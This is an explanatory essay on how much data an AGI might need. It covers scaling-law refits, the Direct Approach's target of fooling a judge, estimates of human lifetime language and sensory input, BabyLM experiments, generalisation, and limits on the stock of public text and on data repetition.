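No single formula has become standard, but *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) still describes the Chinchilla form as arguably the most popular. Researchers now refit its constants for each dataset and type of model. For example, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to results on C4, a collection of web text, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set equal.

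The form itself also has problems. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but when fitted only to smaller runs it predicts larger ones worse the further it has to extrapolate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced errors of several percent to models that are very large or very small for their data. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, which implies that the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the model's size. In their measurements it does, because increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power $k$:

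$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the Chinchilla law. On two large sets of training runs, Videau and colleagues found $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own set, the new formula cut the average error on the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%, even though the old formula had fitted the smaller models almost perfectly. On the original Chinchilla data, $k$ is much closer to 1, and the two formulas do about equally well.

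### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models reach a given loss with less data, but the Chinchilla law limits how far increasing model size can reduce the data requirement. As $N$ grows without limit, the size penalty approaches zero, so the data penalty can equal the whole gap between $L$ and $E$. The reduction in data therefore depends on how much of that gap was originally due to model size.

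Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so increasing $N$ by 1% and cutting $D$ by 1% leaves the amount of computation unchanged. If the model already makes the best use of its computation, that swap must also leave the loss unchanged. This requires

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The size penalty is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and the whole gap is $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. A model of unlimited size trained on $D'$ tokens has a gap of $B/D'^{\beta}$. Setting the two gaps equal gives

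$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The data required falls by a factor of about 8.5 with the 2022 constants and about 7.1 with the refit. Under the refit, a model of unlimited size could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses this calculation to claim that infinitely many weights would cut the data needed by a factor of only about ten. He concludes that making current models bigger can't close the gap between the amount of data they need and the amount a person needs, which he puts at a factor of thousands to millions.

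Patel adds that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the newer fits support him. In the formula from Videau and colleagues, two models with equal losses must have equal sums inside the brackets, so $k$ drops out of the calculation. Their four sets of constants give savings between 2.6 and 8.6. The Chinchilla form fitted to the same runs gives savings between 4 and 14.

The limit of about ten applies only to models that make the best use of their training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train some small models on far more data than the optimal ratio would give, because small models are cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, most of the gap is due to the model's size, and by the refit a model of unlimited size could match it with about 170 times less data.

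The saving could also be smaller than calculated, because the calculation depends on a huge model trained on little data, and such models may do worse than the formula predicts. In the Chinchilla data, the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight had surprisingly high losses, up to 70% above those of other models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain this and left the five runs out of their main fit.

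### From a target loss to an amount of data

To estimate the required data from a scaling law, we need a target loss. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way of choosing one, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach. They assume that if an expert judge can't distinguish a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. The target is then the loss at which the model can fool the judge for long enough.

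The judge begins with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text, and updates those odds by Bayes' rule after each token. If a token has probability $p$ in human writing and $q$ according to the model, it shifts the log-odds towards "human" by $\ln(p/q)$. Averaged over human text, this shift is the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, or $L - E$ if the fitted $E$ really is that entropy. To reach odds of $O$ to 1, the judge therefore needs about

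$$k \approx \frac{\ln O}{L - E}$$

tokens. (This $k$ is a number of tokens, unrelated to the exponent in the previous formula.) At odds of 9 to 1, which means 90% confidence, $\ln O$ is about 2.2. Chinchilla has a gap of about 0.157 nats by the refit, so an ideal judge would catch it after about 14 tokens.

Now take a document of 13,000 tokens, roughly a long scientific paper. For the judge to need the whole paper, the gap must be at most $2.197/13{,}000$, or about 0.00017 nats per token. With a model of unlimited size, the gap is just $B/D^{\beta}$, so

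$$D = \left(\frac{B\,k}{\ln O}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Barnett and Besiroglu also account for people being slower than an ideal judge. If a human judge needs 50 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence, the gap can be 50 times as large.

| Constants | Tokens to fool an ideal judge | Tokens to fool a judge 50 times slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
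| 2022, unrounded | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | $3 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2024 refit | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |

These figures are for a model of unlimited size. A model that made the best use of its computation would need seven to nine times as much data. Patel estimates that the best current models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or from $10^{13}$ to somewhat above $10^{14}$. The lowest figure in the table is close to that range, but the highest is hundreds of millions of times larger than $10^{14}$.

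### Why the answer is so unstable

For an ideal judge, the data estimates from the printed 2022 constants and from the refit differ by a factor of about 2,600, although both sets of constants describe the same experiments and predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla. Rounding $\beta$ to two decimal places accounts for a factor of 2.5. The formula raises a number in the millions to the power $1/\beta$, so a small change in $\beta$ changes the estimate greatly.

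It magnifies other uncertainties in the same way. A document ten times longer requires about 540 times as much data by the refit, and about 3,200 times as much by the unrounded 2022 constants. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues what length of text a model would have to sustain to transform the economy. The central 70% of their estimated distribution ran from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens. By the refit, the top of that range requires more than 30,000 times as much data as the bottom. Their range for how many times slower people are than an ideal judge was also wide, from about 10 to 289.

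The extrapolation also goes far beyond the evidence. The largest Chinchilla runs used about 500 billion tokens, and the refit's estimate for an ideal judge is about 50 million times more. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that predictions can diverge widely over much shorter extrapolations. They took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, fitted the law in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. At 20 tokens per weight, this means the number of training tokens needed differed by a factor of about 4 to 12, even though the extrapolation increased the number of tokens by only a factor of 17. Some of the disagreement reflects imperfect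 fitting. But in a synthetic example where both fits were provably within 1% of the best possible, their estimates of the computation needed still differed by a factor of 75.

Changing the form of the law changes the estimate even more. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to their own full set of runs, reaching the 13,000-token target for an ideal judge requires about $10^{30}$ tokens. That is tens of billions of times more than $2 \times 10^{19}$, and the law that gives the larger number predicts the measured losses better. Evidently we can infer very little from the measured losses about what happens this close to $E$, so neither number is a serious estimate of what AGI needs.

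### Is the target the right one?

The Direct Approach would have several problems even if the scaling law were perfectly accurate. Barnett and Besiroglu present it as a soft upper bound because indistinguishability is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play excellent Go in a style that no one would mistake for a person's. Likewise, a model could reason as well as any scientist and still be identifiable by its choice of adjectives, and the Direct Approach would require more data to remove that habit.

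The bound is probably very loose for this reason. Patel argues that AI companies' revenue shows how valuable their models already are for common office tasks, even though an ideal judge would, by Barnett and Besiroglu's standard, identify the writing of a model like Chinchilla within a sentence. The method also assigned some probability to amounts of computation that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust their forecast. Epoch AI presents the later version, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, as an illustration of what extrapolation predicts and not as its authors' overall view.

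It's less clear that meeting the target is sufficient. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a piece of work is good. Under the target for an ideal judge, the model can have about 2.2 nats of excess loss over a 13,000-token paper. Suppose the paper's argument depends on one token, to which a competent author would give a probability of 99% and the model gives 50%. This adds only 0.68 nats of loss, so the model could meet the target while guessing at the step on which the argument depends. Barnett and Besiroglu recognised that the link between loss and measured skills needed more work. They suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers can check how much computation mastery took.

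Another problem is that the loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but the judge reads text that the model wrote. Suppose a model matches people exactly, except that once in every 10,000 tokens, on average, it produces a word no person would use there. This adds only about 0.0001 nats per token to its loss, which is within the target. Yet almost three quarters of its 13,000-token papers would contain at least one such word, and one is enough for the judge to tell that a model wrote the paper.

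If judges are slow to tell a model's work from a person's, the target is easier to reach, but the argument that the model is competent is weaker. When judges miss most of the differences, some of those differences may be errors. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they were 90% sure who wrote it. We would still need to know whether the clues people overlook matter.

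The method also assumes that the fitted $E$ is the entropy of text. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists among its key assumptions that models will keep improving as predicted. In a discussion of *A Proposed Method for Forecasting AI*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that $E$ is only the limit for one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, and needn't be the entropy of anything. Later evidence supports this objection. When Videau and colleagues changed the formula, the fitted $E$ fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on one set of runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on another. They explain that none of the models is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a permanent floor from a penalty that is still slowly shrinking.

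This is a serious problem because the refit's standard error for $E$ is 0.03 nats, almost 180 times the gap that the 13,000-token target allows. If the true entropy is 0.03 nats below the fitted $E$, a model that appeared to meet the target would fool an ideal judge for only about 73 tokens.

### Better algorithms and reinforcement learning

A scaling law describes a particular training method, and a better method would have different constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied diffusion models, a different type of language model from those in the Chinchilla experiments. The optimal model size and amount of data grew with computation at similar rates, but the optimal amount of data for a given amount of computation was 2.2 to 6.7 times the amount under the Chinchilla law. Data quality matters too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that models trained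 on better data do best with fewer tokens per weight.

Reinforcement learning is harder to include, because a law for predicting text has no term for rewards. Patel treats it as a way of generating data, since the model learns to predict those of its own attempts that pass a check. He says the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. If these attempts count towards $D$, the number of tokens can grow without anyone writing more text. But $E$ then refers to a different mixture of text, and the constants fitted to web pages no longer apply.

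Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks most of the progress came from more and better data. His main evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's outputs, but they can't see its training tricks, so he infers that data matters more. This evidence is indirect, because competitors could also discover similar tricks on their own. Even if he is right, the older curves would predict the performance of current systems poorly, because the data has changed.

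### Can theory predict the exponent?

Since so much depends on $\beta$, it would help to derive it from the properties of text instead of fitting it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to do this for models limited only by their data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory relies on two measurable properties of a body of text.

One is that tokens further apart are less strongly related. The strength of the relationship between tokens $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-c}$. (Cagnetta and colleagues call this exponent $\beta$, but here $\beta$ is already the exponent in the Chinchilla law.) In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise in these correlations is about $D^{-1/2}$ in size, so a model can detect a relationship only if $n^{-c}$ is larger than that. The longest useful context therefore grows as

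$$n^* \approx D^{1/(2c)}.$$

The other fact is that longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. The best possible loss given $n$ previous tokens approaches its floor roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, the remaining loss is mostly due to the context it can't yet use. Substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives

$$L - E \propto D^{-\gamma/(2c)}.$$

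For TinyStories, a collection of AI-generated short stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $c = 0.88$. Doubling the useful context therefore takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20% of the excess loss. The predicted data exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They tested these predictions by training small models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The theory has no adjustable constants, and the losses fell at about the rates it predicted. The theory also implies that learning curves for contexts of different lengths should coincide after rescaling, and they largely did. The second test is more impressive because many theories could match a single slope by luck.

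The theory still uses trained models to measure $\gamma$, because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text rather than of the model. The tests covered only useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same mechanism operates in modern models, which train on trillions of tokens and have contexts of over 100,000 tokens.

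The predicted exponents are about half as large as the Chinchilla ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their curves without a separate floor, which tends to lower the exponent. In the formula from Videau and colleagues, the data exponent for an unlimited model is $k\beta$, which they estimate from their fits to be between 0.15 and 0.20. That is close to the theory's predictions, but it could be a coincidence, since the texts were different.

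Cagnetta and colleagues mention rival theories that link the exponent to the number of dimensions in which data vary, or to many separate pieces of knowledge, some far rarer than others. They also cite experiments with random walks on graphs, in which loss follows a power law although the data contain no obvious power law.

Even if the theory is right, it predicts only the exponent, and a data requirement also depends on $B$ and $E$. It also doesn't set a minimum for every possible learner. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure, transformers (the usual architecture for language models) behave as the theory predicts, but another type of network learns from less data because its design builds in an assumption that suits the language. They suggest that an undiscovered architecture or learning algorithm might similarly learn natural text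 from less data.

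## What humans and existing models show about how much data is enough

People reach general intelligence on one lifetime's data, so the data in a human childhood is an upper bound on $n^*$, the least data any possible learner needs. Language models could need more, because nobody knows how to build a learner that works the way a brain does.

Very little of that data has to be written. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *The Einstein Test* that human-level intelligence has existed throughout human history, including long periods with far less human-made data than today. People also reach it after growing up on very different data. Benrimoh and colleagues infer that something in the brain's blueprint matters more than access to any particular amount of data.

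### Words heard in a lifetime

*The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18. Patel, who wrote the piece, puts the total at roughly 200 million tokens. (It would be 280 million at three quarters of a word per token, but the difference hardly matters here.) His range for frontier models (the most capable at any given time) starts at ten trillion tokens, which is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

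Developmental research gives somewhat lower numbers. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, cite studies that put a child's exposure at 3 to 7 million words a year, or up to about 100 million by age 12. At that yearly rate, an 18-year-old would have heard 54 to 126 million. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite a faster rate, about 50 million words by age five, when children already process grammar much as adults do.

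*AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page by a parent of two young children, assumes a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which comes to 105 million words by age four. The author calls this ludicrously high, but an overestimate still works as an upper bound, and this one is tens of thousands of times smaller than 10 trillion tokens. The various counts differ by only a factor of a few, which is too little to explain the gap in language data.

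### Counting the senses

Children also see, hear, touch and move, and estimates of how much data this provides vary enormously. Patel puts the total by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting the raw activity of the eye gives a far higher figure. If 130 million light-sensitive cells each send one bit ten times a second for 30 years, they produce about 150 petabytes, or about $3 \times 10^{16}$ tokens at 5 bytes per token. The other senses add only a few percent.

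In 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the data in a text corpus with the data a child receives through the optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on LessWrong, sets out his calculation. Two million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, deliver about 1.15 petabytes by age four. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each takes up 20 terabytes, so the child has received over 50 times as much data.

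The essay corrects several of these figures. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first. Together, the eyes deliver about 12 million bits a second, or 300 terabytes by age 12. The largest published text corpora have grown to about 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes. The child's advantage therefore shrinks to about 4 times as much data, or about 15 times if we count each token as only 4 bits because text is partly predictable.

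| Estimate | Period | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel, all senses | To adulthood | $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ |
| Optic nerves, corrected, at 2 bytes per token | To age 12 | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Optic nerves at LeCun's rates, 2 bytes per token | To age 12 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Raw senses, 5 bytes per token | To age 30 | $3 \times 10^{16}$ |

Most of the spread comes from how much compression each estimate assumes. In the raw count, the eye's light-sensitive cells produce 1.3 billion bits a second, which the eye compresses to about 10 million before sending them through the optic nerve. Much of that is still repetitive, since a child looking at a wall receives almost the same picture every second. Patel doesn't show how he reached his figure of 100 billion tokens, but spread over 18 years of waking life, it is about 260 tokens a second. At 2 bytes per token, this is a few thousand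 times less than the corrected optic-nerve rate.

Whether people are data-efficient depends on this choice. By Patel's count, a frontier model gets far more data than a person, but by the raw count, a person gets hundreds of times more than a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Neither count measures how much of the stream a child can learn from. Chollet's unit, which includes only relevant information that is new to the learner, would settle the question if anyone could measure it for a child.

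### Evidence from blind and deaf people

Patel argues that sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in a comment on the LessWrong essay. As he recalls, more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as capable except at tasks that require sight.

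This is a good argument for lowering the bound, since one person who reaches general intelligence on less data is enough to lower it. If Byrnes is right about the share, a blind child receives less than $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ bits by age 12, about a seventh of the information in a 40-trillion-token corpus. But if the essay's guess is right and the other senses roughly double the visual total, losing sight only halves the data, and a blind child still receives about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains.

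Patel and Byrnes don't cite any studies, and their examples of people who do without sight or hearing don't show that people could do without sensory data altogether. Someone who lost their sight after infancy had already learned from seeing. The remaining senses can also supply much of the same information, as when a blind child learns the shape of a cup by holding it. Even deafblind people can touch things, move around and find out what happens when they act, which a model reading text can't do.

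Patel goes further and says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but he gives no count. Sign languages are full languages, so a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

### Does evolution count as pretraining?

Natural selection shaped the newborn brain over a very long period. On one view, this was the human equivalent of pretraining, so it's unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from random weights.

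The main reply is that the genome is too small to store what pretraining produces. It holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte for each base pair, which needs only 2 bits.) *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) compares this with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The genome has only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses, so genes can't set each connection separately. *AI Learning Efficiency* notes that even a small language model with 8 billion weights needs about 12 gigabytes. It adds that genes don't vary with the language a child grows up speaking, so they can't store English or Japanese.

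I think this reply refutes the idea that people inherit something like a trained model, but it doesn't show that what they inherit is negligible. At 4 bits per token, the 200 million tokens of language in Patel's count contain about 100 megabytes of information, which is less than the genome does. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but that part could be substantial compared with everything a person hears and reads while growing up.

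A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, described in the LessWrong essay, shows how much people rely on prior knowledge. They altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the altered one, which they explored almost at random. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a learning program that had never used them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge came from evolution and how much from childhood.

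Patel thinks evolution mostly found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the targets that learning aims at. He credits the researcher Adam Marblestone with the view that the targets were the more important discovery. For example, a child who enjoys novelty and wants attention will seek out informative experiences without knowing that they are informative. Results from machines provide some support for this. The LessWrong essay describes game-playing programs that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a set, including some in which ordinary rewards are so rare that earlier programs had learned almost nothing.

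Better learning rules can also save data. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions. After about two hours of play per game, it outscored people on 15 of 26 Atari games. On one of the others, a detective game that requires long exploration, it scored 100 points, while the human score was about 70,000. Byrnes expects that some undiscovered method of this general kind explains most of the human advantage, but he objects that such systems replace real experience with a great deal of imagined practice. He doubts that people get much of their advantage this way, because a person replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new at the time.

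The genome's size also limits only how much information evolution stored, not how much data evolution used to find it. The LessWrong essay describes each animal's lifetime as a single trial in a search that lasted hundreds of millions of years. Repeating that search blindly would take an astronomical amount of data, but engineers can reason about learning rules and test them quickly. The human example therefore supports the claim that a learner starting with at most 750 megabytes of inherited information, plus the cell that reads it, can reach general intelligence in one lifetime. We can't infer from it how much data engineers would need to rediscover that information.

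### Brain size and horizon length

The main estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* used the brain's size as a guide to how large a model would have to be, but didn't assume that the model would learn as efficiently as a brain.

Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs each second and assumed that a sufficiently capable model would need a broadly similar amount. From this she estimated how many weights the model would have. She then used the observed behaviour of neural networks to estimate how many training samples a model of that size would need. In her estimate, the number of samples grows somewhat more slowly than the number of weights.

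The last step was to decide how much experience counts as one sample. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must act, on average, before it is clear whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for a model learning to run research projects, because the result depends on whether a project succeeded.

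Suppose a brain-sized model needs $10^{13}$ samples (a round number for illustration). It would need about 300,000 years of experience if each sample lasts one second, and 190 billion years if each lasts a week. Many copies of the model could gather the experience in parallel, but someone would still have to supply the tasks. Cotra considered horizons from about a second to many years, so the horizon alone could change the data requirement by many orders of magnitude.

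*Fermi estimate of future training runs* is a shorter calculation that builds on Cotra's work. It assumes a brain-equivalent model has $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ weights and uses an early scaling law to estimate that training it would take $10^{12}$ to $10^{26}$ data points. In that law, data grows with model size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, so uncertainty about the model's size accounts for at most four of the 14 orders of magnitude in the range. The rest comes from the law's other constants, which depend largely on how much feedback a task provides. The author meant these figures as upper bounds that assume no major improvement in algorithms, and later noted that they didn't account for the Chinchilla results. Today's training sets already fall within the lower part of the range.

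Critics complained that Cotra's report said little about which data a model would need. A model trained only on chess won't learn to cook, even if it gets the ten trillion samples the formula calls for. One suggestion was to list the things a typical person can do and identify which experiences are necessary to learn each one. This would at least describe the data, but it would be difficult because people often learn the same thing in different ways, as blind and sighted children do.

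### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters growing up. The competition allows at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The first round's corpus mixed transcribed speech, children's books, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

The most common test shows a model two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's majority answer scores 96%. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models trained on about as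 much data as a child gets also learn many kinds of more complex constructions.

So a learner without built-in rules of grammar can pick up a large part of English grammar from roughly the number of words a child hears. Wilcox and colleagues, who helped to organise the challenge, draw a similar conclusion but caution that the training methods are often unlike anything a child does. The winner of the first round went through its corpus hundreds of times. Later rounds limited models to ten passes, which for a corpus of 100 million words still means reading a billion words.

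The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "the boy who is tall is running" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Bazin and colleagues report that models hardly beat chance on such questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. They conclude that the results neither prove nor disprove that children need inborn knowledge of grammar.

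They also found that speech addressed to children had no consistent advantage over other text. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of either children's conversations or Wikipedia scored the same on the main grammar test. If children learn efficiently because parents speak to them simply, the models don't benefit in the same way.

Progress has also slowed in the main track. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the best new entry trained on 100 million words averaged 58.4% on language tasks, while versions of the previous year's winner, retrained under the new ten-pass limit, reached up to 63%. Some models matched a 70-billion-weight model on the main grammar test but fell short of people on tests of understanding. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a multilingual track,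 which should help show whether the earlier results depend on English.

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability is especially relevant to general intelligence, but Charpentier and colleagues found that it doesn't emerge reliably at BabyLM scale. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times Patel's count for a whole childhood. Children can pick up a new word or game from a few examples long before they have heard that much language.

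These failures show that competence at grammar and the ability to learn flexibly can require very different amounts of data, even for the same kind of model, but they don't put a lower bound on $n^*$.

### Existing models as a second existence proof

If everyone agreed that some frontier model of 2026 was an AGI, its training data would by definition be enough for a method that engineers already know how to use. Counting only language, this upper bound on the data needed would be far looser than the human one, but more useful to anyone trying to build such a system. If the model had trained on 100 trillion tokens, the bound would be 200,000 times lower than the $2 \times 10^{19}$ tokens that the refitted Chinchilla law gives for fooling an ideal judge.

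There is no agreement that any existing model is generally intelligent. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, said it was not claiming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, although the model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of two test set-ups. Someone with a less demanding definition could reasonably say that existing models already give an upper bound on the data needed, but under a stricter definition no amount of data has yet been shown to be enough.

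We also don't know what the bound would be, because developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose their training data. The LessWrong essay lists totals for several open models, from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Even a published total can leave out a lot. It may not include the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and if another model wrote part of the training text, the data used to train that model arguably counts too.

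### How poorly models generalise

Patel argues that pretrained models learn new skills more slowly than educated adults do. He says that teaching a model each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write worked examples and marking schemes, whereas a trained programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. If he is right, pretraining isn't only a slow way of catching up with evolution and childhood, because a model that had caught up should learn its next skill about as quickly as an educated adult.

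Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considered a fundamental problem. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, and another who practises for 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. He thought today's models resemble the first student because developers train them so heavily on the kinds of problem they will face in tests.

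Sutskever also argued that evolution doesn't fully explain how well people generalise. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so inherited knowledge could explain why people learn those skills quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. He took this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning. The argument is plausible, though it doesn't rule out inherited abilities that happen to be useful for mathematics, such as a sense of space.

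The LessWrong essay replies that models also learn quickly once they have good representations. A frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software correctly after reading the manual once. This shows at least some of the gap comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks, but it doesn't explain why developers still need so many examples for the skills Patel describes.

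Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats poor generalisation and the need for a lot of data as closely linked, because both make a model weak where data is scarce. It also distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games, so a better algorithm could reduce the data needed for many skills at once. Forethought expects AI systems to discover one, after which a machine would need no more examples of a job than a person does. The human example supports only the claim that such an algorithm is possible, not the forecast that AI systems will discover it.

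Learning to drive is still a disputed example. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and that even counting the 16 years of experience before that, the total is at least a thousand times less than self-driving cars have needed. The LessWrong essay replies that those years are the teenager's pretraining, and that a car's computer can hold only a fairly small model, which needs more data to make up for its size. Byrnes accepts that the comparison with practice hours alone is unfair. But he points out that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more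 than a teenager's practice.

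## How far a fixed stock of data can be stretched

Nobody has yet found an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does, so developers depend on the text people have already written. They can train on it more than once, change the training method so that the model learns more from each page, or have models write new text.

### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

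Villalobos and colleagues estimate how much text the indexed web contains. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model did best when researchers threw away 90% of the raw web text. They conclude that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the web without much loss of performance. If developers keep 20%, about 100 trillion tokens remain. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5. Multiplying by three gives the figure of 300 trillion tokens, so only about a third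 of that total is distinct text.

The estimate replaced a 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That forecast assumed that about half of good training text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so it counted only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, and that repeating data does little harm at first.

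The new median date for a single training run to use the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding private messages and closed social media platforms would raise the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the date by only a year and a half. Epoch AI's online list of key findings had no newer estimate of the stock in September 2026, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

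### What repetition is worth

One complete pass through a dataset is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each pass teaches the model slightly less than the one before. If each pass loses a fraction $\delta$ of the previous pass's value, a dataset of $U$ different tokens is worth

$$U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \dots\right]$$

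fresh tokens. For small $\delta$, the sum after $R$ repeats (not counting the first pass) is close to

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right),$$

where $R^*$ is about $1/\delta$. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted this formula to 182 training runs and found $R^* = 15.4$, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. As the number of repeats grows, the exponential term vanishes and $D'$ approaches $U(1 + 15.4)$. Repetition can therefore never make a dataset worth more than 16.4 times its size.

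| Passes through the data | Value in passes over fresh data |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
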